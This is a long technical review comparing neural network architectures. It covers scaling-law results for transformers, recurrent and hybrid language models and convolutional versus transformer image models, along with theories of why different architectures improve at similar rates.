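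At 60 million parameters, however, Mamba 2 was slightly ahead of the transformer, 1.146 to 1.155. The pure Gated DeltaNet's lead also shrank, from 0.075 at that size to 0.005 at 1 billion. The exact gaps are unreliable because the models' true sizes differ somewhat from the nominal ones. Still, Mamba 2's reversal shows that a design that matches the transformer at a small scale can fall behind at a larger scale tested in the same study.

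*Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026), a separate study led by researchers at Meta, compared a transformer and Mamba 2 with two kinds of hybrid, using models of about 1 billion parameters. One hybrid alternates attention and Mamba layers, and the other also runs the two side by side within some layers. The researchers first trained each model on the same amount of data, 60 billion tokens, and then matched the models by computation.

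| Architecture | Loss with equal data | Loss with equal computation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 2.750 |
| Mamba 2 | 2.758 | 2.736 |
| Hybrid with alternating layers | 2.735 | 2.716 |
| Hybrid with both inside some layers | 2.728 | 2.709 |

The transformer outperforms Mamba 2 when both train on the same amount of text, but Mamba 2 does better when both use the same amount of computation. The hybrids outperform both models in either comparison. Attention takes so much computation on this experiment's 8,000-token passages that Mamba 2 could process 73 billion tokens with the computation the transformer needs for 60 billion. Which comparison is more relevant depends on whether a developer is short of text or of chips.

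A small share of attention layers gave most of the benefit of combining attention with Mamba. A model with one attention layer and twelve Mamba layers reached a loss of 2.741 on equal data, lower than either pure architecture. A model with equal numbers of each reached 2.725. But hybrids with attention in the first layer did worse than the pure architectures.

These grids of variants partly address the concern that researchers publish only successful designs, because both groups also reported failures. Most of the variants came close to the transformer or beat it. This supports the many-routes reading, but only to a limited extent, because every variant recombines parts that had already worked elsewhere.

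Bae and colleagues also found large differences in abilities that the loss barely reflects. In one test, they hid a seven-digit number in a long passage and asked the model for it. Mamba 2 often failed when the number was far back in the text, despite its competitive loss, and the transformer failed on passages longer than those it was trained on. The hybrids could still retrieve the number in passages up to about one and a half times that length. After further training to summarise government reports, Mamba 2 scored 13.1, the transformer 20.6, and the two hybrids 19.6 and 20.8.

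The two studies also agree that the best way to divide a computing budget between model size and training text depends on the architecture, which a comparison at one size could miss. Bae and colleagues trained models from 100 million to 3 billion parameters and found that, for a given budget, Mamba 2 does best with a larger model and less text than the transformer, with hybrids in between. Merrill and colleagues project that, for 10^22 operations, the best transformer would have 13.5 billion parameters, the best hybrid 21.6 billion and the best pure Gated DeltaNet 26 billion. Training every architecture with the same number of tokens per parameter can therefore favour one of them, even when nothing else differs.

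In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) covered an even wider range, from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and from 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM is a redesigned LSTM whose large models use a form of memory that chips can train in parallel. Beck and colleagues report that it consistently reached a lower loss than transformers for the same computation. Some of them developed the xLSTM, so independent replication would be valuable, but the result agrees with the findings for Gated DeltaNet.

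Comparing only released models would have led to the opposite conclusion. On multiple-choice science questions, Merrill and colleagues measured scores of 36.9 for a released 7-billion-parameter xLSTM and 70.0 for their hybrid, but the xLSTM had trained on different text and about a third as many tokens.

### How far the LSTM falls behind

The original LSTM gives a very different result. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, an early-style transformer and an LSTM of a kind available in 2012. They trained all three on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each.

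They first measured individual improvements on a small transformer by swapping out one component at a time, such as the activation function, the normalisation or the optimiser. Most of these improvements reduced the required computation by less than half. All the tested changes together, including the step from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7. The combined gain may be smaller because some of the improvements solve the same problem, so the second one adds less.

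The factor of 7.9 applies at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer can reach with about 10^15 operations. At a stricter target of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computation as the transformer. The gap widened because the transformer's loss fell faster as the training computation, C, increased. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's to C^−0.067. The LSTM's disadvantage therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in computation.

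The early-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one. Later improvements to the transformer therefore reduced the compute needed by a nearly constant factor, while the savings from replacing the LSTM with the transformer grew with scale. This may be one reason why estimates of those savings vary so much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that they were about 77-fold for the largest compute budgets of 2017.

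The experiments were very small, though. The largest LSTM had a single recurrent layer and 20.5 million parameters. The table that converts tokens into vectors (50,257 tokens, with a width of 384) takes up 19.3 million of those, which leaves only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The transformers grew deeper as well as wider. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one, but the study did not test the deep stacks with shortcut connections that modern recurrent networks use.

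The LSTM read passages of 128 tokens, but during training the error signal propagated back through only 32 of them, following an established recipe for LSTMs, whereas the transformer could learn from connections across the whole passage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs. Their data also cannot be used to test Gwern's claim of a plateau beyond 100 million parameters, because no model was close to that size.

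### Reconstructing a decade of progress

Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and could account for only about a 76-fold reduction at that scale, even after including outside estimates for better data, better tokenisers and models that use only part of their weights for each token.

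Gundlach and colleagues therefore extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical large budget in 2023. At that budget, moving from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, dividing the budget better between parameters and data gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the remaining improvements give a 2.6-fold gain. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two account for 88 percent of the total.

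The factor of 3.7 reflects a correction to advice from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), who recommended using most of any extra computation to train larger models. Under their rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and training data only as C^0.27, where C is the amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after their model. Later work traced the earlier error to small models, parameters left out of the count and a badly chosen warm-up period. The same kind of error could affect the LSTM's exponent, which also comes from small models with uncertain tuning.

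The reconstruction falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and tokenisers as too uncertain, but these might account for up to a factor of 5. One critique also suggests that the estimate may be about ten times too high.

The extrapolation covers a factor of roughly 100,000 in computation. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485, and if it were 25 percent larger, the total would rise to 35,860. Both figures assume that the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10^16 operations. In either case, the move to transformers and the better division of the budget make up most of the gain, so the finding that progress was concentrated in a few changes is more reliable than any particular total.

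The apparent rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that share a design twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow, but its efficiency doesn't change when measured against an ordinary transformer. A high historical rate may therefore include little that would help developers improve on their current models.

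As Christiano pointed out, nobody can observe what researchers would have built without the transformer, so a 352-fold gain from one change of architecture doesn't necessarily contradict the view that many architectures can lead to similar results. Gated DeltaNet and the xLSTM later succeeded, which shows that other workable designs existed. But both borrow many parts from the transformer, so their success doesn't show how soon anyone would have found them without it.

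### Whether the exponents differ

The studies are easier to compare when their exponents are in the same form. In the scaling law with exponents α for parameters and β for data, the best possible loss falls as a power of computation, with exponent αβ/(α + β). Applying this formula to the free fits of Merrill and colleagues gives exponents that can be compared with those of Gundlach and colleagues.

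| Study | Architecture | Exponent for computation | Difference from that study's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Transformer | 0.115 | |
| Merrill and colleagues | Hybrid | 0.111 | −4% |
| Merrill and colleagues | Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.101 | −12% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern transformer | 0.093 | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Early-style transformer | 0.089 | −4% |
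| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM | 0.067 | −28% |

The two studies differ in text, tokeniser and range of sizes, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful. The differences for the hybrid and the pure Gated DeltaNet are well within the uncertainty of the fits, and a lower fitted irreducible loss, E, partly offsets each of them. The LSTM's shortfall is much larger, and assuming a different E changes it little.

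Older results show the same division. Among the studies that Gundlach and colleagues review, Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that changing the architecture had little effect on the scaling exponents. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, a later paper by Tay and colleagues, examines how inductive bias influences scaling.

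The most plausible reconciliation is that older recurrent networks, which train sequentially, scale worse than transformers, while modern ones that train in parallel keep pace. If so, recurrence itself is not the obstacle. The lack of parallel training cannot directly explain the LSTM's deficit either, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, not hours. Slow training would have mattered indirectly, by making large LSTMs impractical and discouraging people from learning how to tune them.

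The size of the memory is a more likely cause. The largest LSTM in the study carried a memory cell of 384 numbers from one token to the next, while each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid 7B carries about 550,000. Olmo Hybrid is hundreds of times larger overall, but it also has many of these layers. Other possible causes are depth, shortcut connections and the longer reach of the error signal. All of these would fit Gwern's requirement about passing signals.

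The missing experiment is to train LSTMs and Gated DeltaNets in the same series of runs, then add the newer features to the LSTM one at a time. If a larger memory or greater depth brought the LSTM's exponent up to the transformer's, researchers would know one requirement for a workable design. If none of the features did, that would count against Gwern's view.

An advantage in the scaling exponent can go unnoticed in small models, so Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

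## Image models and the effect of equal tuning

The LSTM may have scaled badly in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly because few people have studied how to tune one at scale. In image recognition, vision transformers similarly displaced convolutional networks in the early 2020s, but researchers later tested the older design more fairly.

### From convolutions to attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so attention can relate any two parts of the image from the first layer. It has a weaker inductive bias than a convolutional network because its attention layers don't favour nearby patches.

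*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compares six vision transformers, seven ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers) and five hybrids of the two. All 18 models were first trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million labelled images. The transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the ResNets' computation to reach the same average accuracy on five other datasets. The hybrids did slightly better than the transformers when computation was limited, but the difference disappeared in larger models.

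The standard test for image models is ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the model's first choice matches the label. *Scaling Vision Transformers* reports that a vision transformer with two billion parameters set a record of 90.45 percent.

Many comparisons of image models used ResNets close to the original 2015 design, although the architecture and training of convolutional networks had since improved. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou used a modern training procedure to raise an unchanged ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from the typical figure of about 76 percent to 80.4 percent. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents ConvNeXt, an updated convolutional network that matched or outperformed Swin, a leading vision transformer, at similar sizes.

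The choice of convolutional network also matters at larger scale. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) lists results for several models trained on JFT-300M. A large ResNet reached 87.5 percent on ImageNet after 9,900 core-days on Google's TPU chips. A vision transformer reached 88.6 percent after 2,300 core-days, and a newer convolutional network, NFNet-F4+, reached 89.2 percent after 1,860. Part of the ResNet's heavy compute use came from a slow training schedule. Even so, the two convolutional networks differ more from each other in accuracy and compute than the better one differs from the transformer.

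### Parity at equal computation

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained networks from the NFNet family with computation comparable to that used for some large vision transformers. They used between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core hours to train networks of increasing depth and width on JFT-4B, a dataset of about 4 billion labelled images in 30,000 classes. They kept the 2021 architecture and tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate. The loss fell along a straight line when plotted against computation on logarithmic scales, as it does for language models. They then trained each network further on ImageNet and compared the accuracies with published results for vision transformers.

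| Model | Architecture | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Vision transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Vision transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the final training stage raised the NFNet's score to 90.4 percent. The best NFNet trained only on ImageNet reached 86.8 percent, so more data and a larger model together added 3.6 points. Changing the architecture at a similar budget made almost no difference. This fits Chollet's view that the dataset matters more than the architecture, though the 3.6 points also include the effect of extra computation.

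This is not quite a matched comparison. Smith and colleagues didn't retrain the transformers, which had learned from an earlier version of the dataset with 3 billion images, and they estimated the transformers' core hours from measured training speeds. The ranking also depends on the chip. On the older TPU-v3, the vision transformers in the second and third rows took 210,000 and 230,000 core hours, whereas the NFNet would need about 250,000. (The paper prints 250, evidently a slip for 250,000.)

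ImageNet's test set of 50,000 photographs is also too small to separate these models. An accuracy of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 0.26 points either way, as large as the whole range of scores in the table. One transformer used more than twice the computation of the others for a gain within that margin.

Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes the training signal stably through its layers. This condition is close to Gwern's requirement about signals, and both are useful only if researchers can use them to predict which designs will fail.

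Models with equal accuracy can also require very different amounts of training data. *CoAtNet* (2021) describes a hybrid of convolution and attention that scored 88.56 percent on ImageNet, compared with 88.55 percent for a vision transformer that was 2.3 times as large and trained on 23 times as much data. The transformer's training data had less reliable labels, so the difference in architecture may not fully explain why it needed more.

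### Networks with less built-in structure

If convolution and attention are both good enough, perhaps neither is necessary. Tolstikhin and colleagues tested this with Mixer, a network that uses only perceptrons. It cuts the image into patches, then alternates between two kinds of layer. One applies the same small perceptron to each patch separately. The other uses a perceptron to combine values across all the patches, one feature at a time.

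The gap between Mixer and the vision transformer shrank as the training data grew. Trained on ImageNet alone, a Mixer scored 76.4 percent, about 3 points behind a vision transformer of the same size class. Both reached a similar loss on the training images, so the Mixer learned those images about as well but generalised worse to new ones. After training on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of 14 million images, the best Mixer scored 84.2 percent and the transformer 85.3. After training on JFT-300M, they scored 87.9 and 88.6 percent, and the Mixer used less than half the computation.

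Mixer still has considerable structure, because it applies the same weights to every patch. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) removes this weight sharing and uses a plain perceptron that receives the image as one long list of numbers. Shuffling the pixels the same way in every image would not affect what the perceptron could learn, but it would make a convolutional network perform much worse.

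When trained only on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, the best of these perceptrons reached 75.4 percent accuracy, and a small ResNet reached 93.2 percent. A deeper perceptron reached 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10 after first training on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k. But it reached only 51.5 percent on ImageNet, even when Bachmann and colleagues averaged its predictions over 100 crops of each test image.

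Random flips, crops and blends of the training images were essential to these results. Without them, a smaller perceptron scored 69.9 percent on CIFAR-10 instead of 91.5. The altered images train the perceptron to recognize an object wherever it appears in the image, an ability that is partly built into a convolutional network.

The CIFAR-10 result supports porby's claim that fully connected layers could in principle learn what other architectures learn. The ImageNet result shows how much data this may take. Bachmann and colleagues found that the best way to use ten times as much computation on a perceptron is to increase the number of examples about 4.5 times and the number of parameters 2.2 times, whereas for a transformer both should increase equally.

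These perceptrons had normalisation and shortcut connections, so signals could pass through them, yet they scored more than 30 points lower on ImageNet than a Mixer whose initial training used nearly the same images. This counts against Gwern's view that passing signals is enough, but doesn't refute it, because he was writing about scales that large developers can afford, while Bachmann and colleagues used one graphics processor and reduced every image to 64 by 64 pixels.

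### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of other kinds of image show less even results. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes models for three-dimensional medical scans. Larger transformers performed substantially better, but larger convolutional networks brought no consistent benefit, so the final release pairs a small convolutional network with a large transformer. This contradicts the steady improvement that Smith and colleagues found for convolutional networks. The difference could come from the architecture, the type of image or the training method.

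*Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested the same object-detection system on aerial images, once with a convolutional network of 95 million parameters and once with a vision transformer of 97 million. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on a standard measure of detection accuracy, though the transformer trained about 15 percent faster. The paper attributes the accuracy gap to the transformer's greater need for data.

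The length of training can also determine which design performs better. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) compares networks that predict how easily fluid flows through a material from its image. Convolutional networks learned faster, and vision transformers became more accurate only with much longer training. *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025) reports on a vision transformer with its attention replaced by a module related to convolution. The new version was behind the original for most of the 300 passes through ImageNet and overtook it only near the end.

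These results agree with the older finding that models with weaker inductive biases need more data or training. They also limit Smith and colleagues' parity result to models trained on billions of labelled photographs and tested on similar ones.

### Old designs with new settings

Developers of a new architecture adjust its settings repeatedly, but they often take the old architecture's score from an earlier paper. The new design can then win because of the extra tuning. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) measured this effect by letting an automatic tuner choose the settings for three recurrent networks: the LSTM, the newer recurrent highway network, and a design that a search program had found.

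Melis and colleagues compared the networks on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. The best earlier LSTM in their comparison had a perplexity of 69.0, behind the highway network's 65.4 and the automatically designed network's 64.0. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, the highway network 62.2 and the automatically designed network 59.7. Melis and colleagues considered a difference reliable if it was more than about 1 point. The LSTM also had the lowest perplexity on a second collection, but only after they tuned it on that text. With the Penn Treebank settings, its perplexity there was 76.3 instead of 65.9.

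Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues (2019) describe another source of false progress in *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition*. Researchers usually publish their best network without saying how many they tried. When Radosavovic and colleagues drew 100 networks and then 1,000 at random from the same family, the best one came from the larger group 90 percent of the time. This is about what would be expected by chance, since the larger group held 10 out of every 11 networks. They recommend comparing the whole distribution of errors while holding network size constant.

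They also retrained older networks with the settings used for DARTS, a method that searches for architectures automatically. On CIFAR-10, the published errors were 6.61 percent for a ResNet and 2.83 percent for the best DARTS network. With the same training, the errors fell to 3.65 and 2.63 percent. A ResNeXt, a later relative of the ResNet, came within 0.12 percentage points of DARTS.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether architecture search methods were better than picking architectures at random. Earlier random baselines on Penn Treebank had tried one or eight architectures. With about the same computation as DARTS, Li and Talwalkar tried more than 300 and stopped training the unpromising ones early. Their best network had a perplexity of 56.4, against 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10, random search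 had an error of 2.85 percent, against 2.89 percent for ENAS. DARTS did slightly better than random search on both tests.

| Comparison | Original gap | Gap after a fairer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and recurrent highway network, perplexity | LSTM 3.6 behind | LSTM 3.9 ahead |
| LSTM and automatic design, perplexity | LSTM 5.0 behind | LSTM 1.4 ahead |
| ResNet and DARTS, percentage points of error | ResNet 3.8 behind | ResNet 1.0 behind |
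| Random search and DARTS, perplexity | Random search 3.7 behind | Random search 0.7 behind |

Both leads over the LSTM reversed, and about three quarters or more of the DARTS advantage disappeared. The ResNet had half as many parameters as the DARTS network, which may explain some of the remaining gap. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) similarly found that changing the training procedure moved accuracy by more than 3 points, while the largest gain from architecture search over random sampling on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points.

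Random sampling also avoids the selection problem with published architectures, because researchers choose the designs before they know the scores. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, the best of eight random designs came within 0.25 points of the record on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence for the many-routes reading, but only within families that experts had already limited to promising parts. Radosavovic and colleagues found large differences between families. More than 80 percent of their random ResNets had error rates below 8 percent, compared with about 15 percent of similar networks without shortcut connections.

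### Rankings that depend on the dataset

Most of this evidence comes from a few popular datasets, and a design that suits one may not suit another. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, randomly sampled 500 convolutional networks that needed about the same computation per image. They trained each one from scratch on each of nine datasets, then compared the networks' rankings across datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the networks rank in the same order on two datasets, and −1 means the order is reversed.

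| Dataset | Classes | Rank correlation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Insect species | 291 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 |

The zero for concrete means little, because almost every network was nearly perfect on that dataset. The negative values for power lines and natural scenes are more serious, because choosing a network by its ImageNet score would be worse there than choosing at random.

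The number of classes explains part of the difference. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two classes, the networks' ranking became almost unrelated to their ranking on the full dataset, and deeper networks went from slightly better to clearly worse. Comparing each dataset with a version of ImageNet that had a similar number of classes raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.51. But all 500 networks used the same basic training settings, so tuning each one separately might have removed some of the reversals.

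This rules out a general claim that architecture is unimportant. Researchers developed and selected the designs that tie on ImageNet largely by their ImageNet scores, so the ties may partly result from that selection. The same designs could score differently from one another on a new kind of data. The many-routes reading would then depend less on how many designs match the leader on a familiar benchmark than on whether some of them do well where the leader does badly.

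When several designs reach the same accuracy, each is sufficient for that task, data and budget, but a better design may still exist. Sampling more networks gives evidence only about the family sampled. If none of 500 networks drawn at random from a family beat a given score, a researcher could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent of that family would. The family that Tuggener and colleagues used contains no attention layers, so no sample from it, however large, could have included a vision transformer.

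## Theories of why different architectures improve at the same rate

Researchers have proposed several theories of what sets the exponent, and these could help predict how untried architectures would scale. In most of them, the data determines the exponent. If those theories are right, every architecture that learns well enough should improve at the same rate, and a better architecture should only lower the coefficients.

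### Curves that shifted without changing slope

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained models on samples of each dataset, roughly doubling the sample each time, and searched for the best model size at each step.

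"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks on word prediction. As the training text grew, the loss fell with almost the same exponent in both (0.0656, to within 1 percent), so doubling the text lowered the loss by about 4.4 percent. Four-layer LSTMs did about 1.5 percent worse than two-layer ones but gained as much from extra data. Two speech recognisers, one of which used attention, shared an exponent of 0.299. For character prediction, changing the optimiser lowered the loss by about 5 percent and left the exponent nearly the same (0.0936 and 0.0954).

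Hestness and colleagues concluded that better models shift the error curve without making it steeper, and they found nothing that changed the exponent, which sets the curve's steepness. Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones usually fell between 0.07 and 0.35.

The study covered a narrow range of architectures, though. All the language and speech models had recurrent layers, and all the image models were ResNets, so it never compared a recurrent network with a transformer. The word-prediction curves also include the irreducible loss, which makes them look flatter, so 0.0656 is not comparable with the 0.22 that Merrill and colleagues used.

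### Data that vary in many directions

A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but far fewer things about it can vary independently, such as the pose and the lighting. The number of independent directions in which data vary is their intrinsic dimension, d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue that this number sets the exponent. ("Manifold" is the mathematical name for the curved surface on which such data lie.)

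In their account, a network divides the possible inputs into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of every region requires 2^d times as many regions, and so 2^d times as many parameters. If the functions are linear, their error shrinks with the square of the width, and the loss with the fourth power. The excess loss (the loss above the irreducible level) therefore falls as N^(−4/d). Ten times as many parameters cut the excess loss by 90 percent if d = 4, but by only 21 percent if d = 40. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from the number of parameters to the amount of data.

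Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on artificial data they generated with random networks that had 2 to 19 inputs. Because they chose the number of inputs, they knew roughly what d should be before training, and the exponents came out close to 4/d.

The theory fits language models less well. Their exponent implies a dimension d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This is still consistent with the theory, which strictly says only that the exponent is at least 4/d, since data with a simple structure can be easier to fit. But a lower limit can't explain why two architectures improve at the same rate, because their exponents could exceed it by different amounts.

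The dimension d also depends partly on the network, because Sharma and Kaplan estimate it from the network's internal activations. They accept that the architecture may affect it. They expect the best architectures to have the smallest d, but leave measuring d and the exponent across different architectures to others.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and that a network has either learned a given skill or not. The exponent follows from these assumptions in four steps.

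1. Rank the skills from the most to the least used. The share of tokens that need skill k is proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive number. With a = 0.28, the thousandth skill comes up about 370 times less often than the tenth.
2. Each token that needs an unlearned skill adds the same extra loss. If a network has learned the n most common skills, it pays this cost on every token that needs a rarer one. Adding up the shares of those tokens gives an excess loss proportional to n^−a.
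3. Suppose that learning a skill takes τ examples. A text of D tokens contains a number of examples of skill n proportional to D × n^−(1+a). The rarest skill the network can learn is the one for which this number equals τ, so n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(1+a)).
4. Putting this n into the second step gives an excess loss proportional to (D/τ)^(−a/(1+a)).

The data exponent β is therefore a/(1+a), which depends only on how often the text requires each skill. The architecture affects τ, and τ affects only the coefficient B, which is proportional to τ^β. Similarly, if each skill takes up C parameters, a network of N parameters can hold N/C skills, and the parameter exponent α equals a.

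With β = 0.22, a is 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28. Because D and τ appear only as a ratio, an architecture that needs half as many examples per skill reaches any given loss with half the tokens, at any scale. With the same text, its data term is 14 percent lower. It also learns about 72 percent more skills, but the extra skills are rare and barely change the average loss. On this account, the hybrid's lower B in the experiments by Merrill and colleagues means it needs about 43 percent fewer examples per skill than the transformer.

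Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived a/(1+a) from a simpler model, in which a single example is enough to learn a feature. He called the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning and did not know whether the formula held outside it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same exponents from a different model of the data, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. The formula may therefore hold even if skills are not all-or-nothing. Michaud and colleagues regard the assumption that they are as probably their riskiest, and found that the loss on most tokens in real language models improves at several scales.

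### How well the skill account fits

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even, and set the frequencies with a = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle fairly abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and the average loss fell smoothly. But the exponent for training steps was 0.45, not the predicted 0.29. One reason was that rare puzzles took fewer steps than expected, so the way the networks learned changed the exponent even though the data was made to fit the theory.

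For real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted confidently and grouped those for which the training signal would change the same weights, treating each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with rank as k^−1.24, against an expected k^−1.08. They estimated the uncertainty in this exponent at 0.2 or more, and on the puzzles their method returned 1.1 when the true value was 1.4. Exponents between 1.04 and 1.44 correspond to values of β from 0.04 to 0.31, so the result rules out few plausible values of β.

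The theory requires β to equal α/(1+α), which allows a stricter test. Michaud and colleagues found the published exponents too messy to show whether this holds, but their work predates the free fits by Merrill and colleagues.

| Architecture | Fitted α | β that the theory requires | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.219 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.183 | 0.155 | 0.227 |

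The transformer comes close to the theory's prediction. For the pure Gated DeltaNet, β is higher than α, which the theory doesn't allow for any value of a. These fits are too uncertain to refute the theory, but they cause a problem for the best evidence in its favour. Merrill and colleagues found a clear difference in B only after setting both exponents to 0.22, and under the theory the two can never be equal. A fit with β at 0.22 and α at 0.28 would be a fairer test.

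### Skills that an architecture cannot express

Merrill and colleagues extended the skill account to explain why their hybrid learned more from each token. They add the idea that some skills lie outside an architecture's expressivity, the set of computations it can represent with some setting of its weights. Suppose this is true of a share ε of all skills. The network can still approximate such a skill, for example by memorising a large table of common cases, but that takes T′ examples instead of the usual T. If the approximation eventually works just as well, then

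B ∝ (1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β

A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and so a smaller B. The exponent stays the same because the frequencies of the skills have not changed. In the full theory, inexpressible skills may also need more parameters, which would raise A, or never reach as low a loss, which would raise E. Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in A or E between their architectures, so they prefer the version in which inexpressible skills differ only in the number of examples they need.

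This version has two unknowns: the share of skills an architecture cannot express, and how many times more examples it needs for those skills. The measured coefficients do not test it, because they give only one ratio to fit. If the hybrid can express every skill, the transformer's 13.4 percent higher B would follow if the transformer could not express 20 percent of skills and needed ten times as many examples for those. It would also follow from 8 percent of skills and a hundred times as many examples, or 4 percent and a thousand times as many. An independent estimate of either unknown would make the theory much easier to refute.

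Two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful. First, it assumes that the skills the less expressive architecture cannot express are equally common among frequent and rare skills. If they were mostly rare, that architecture would fall further behind as training reached them, and its exponent would look worse. Second, the preferred version of the theory assumes that a memorised table takes up no more parameters than a compact rule, when it should take up more.

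One of their own experiments may also count against the theory. The Gated DeltaNet in the hybrid has an extension called negative eigenvalues, which allows an update to reverse the sign of part of the memory. Researchers believe the network is less expressive without this extension, but it scaled almost identically when Merrill and colleagues left the extension out. They point out that even this weaker version might be more expressive than a transformer. Hybrids built with Mamba 2, which is less expressive, performed worse. This agrees with the theory, but the cause could be some other advantage of Gated DeltaNet, such as more stable training.

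### Exponents calculated from text

The skill account is circular because its value for a comes from the exponent that the account is supposed to explain. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* by calculating the exponent from two properties of the text.

One theory predicts how fast loss falls with more data from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which was found to be roughly as n^−c. A sample of D tokens gives only a noisy estimate of these correlations, with noise that shrinks as 1/√D. The correlations are therefore detectable only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2c)), so more data lets a model use tokens further back. The second property is how much those extra tokens help predict the next one.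 When a model is given the previous n tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its minimum shrinks as n^−u. Together, these properties imply that the excess loss falls as D^(−u/(2c)).

| Text | u | c | Predicted exponent | Increase in text needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42× |
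| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 140× |

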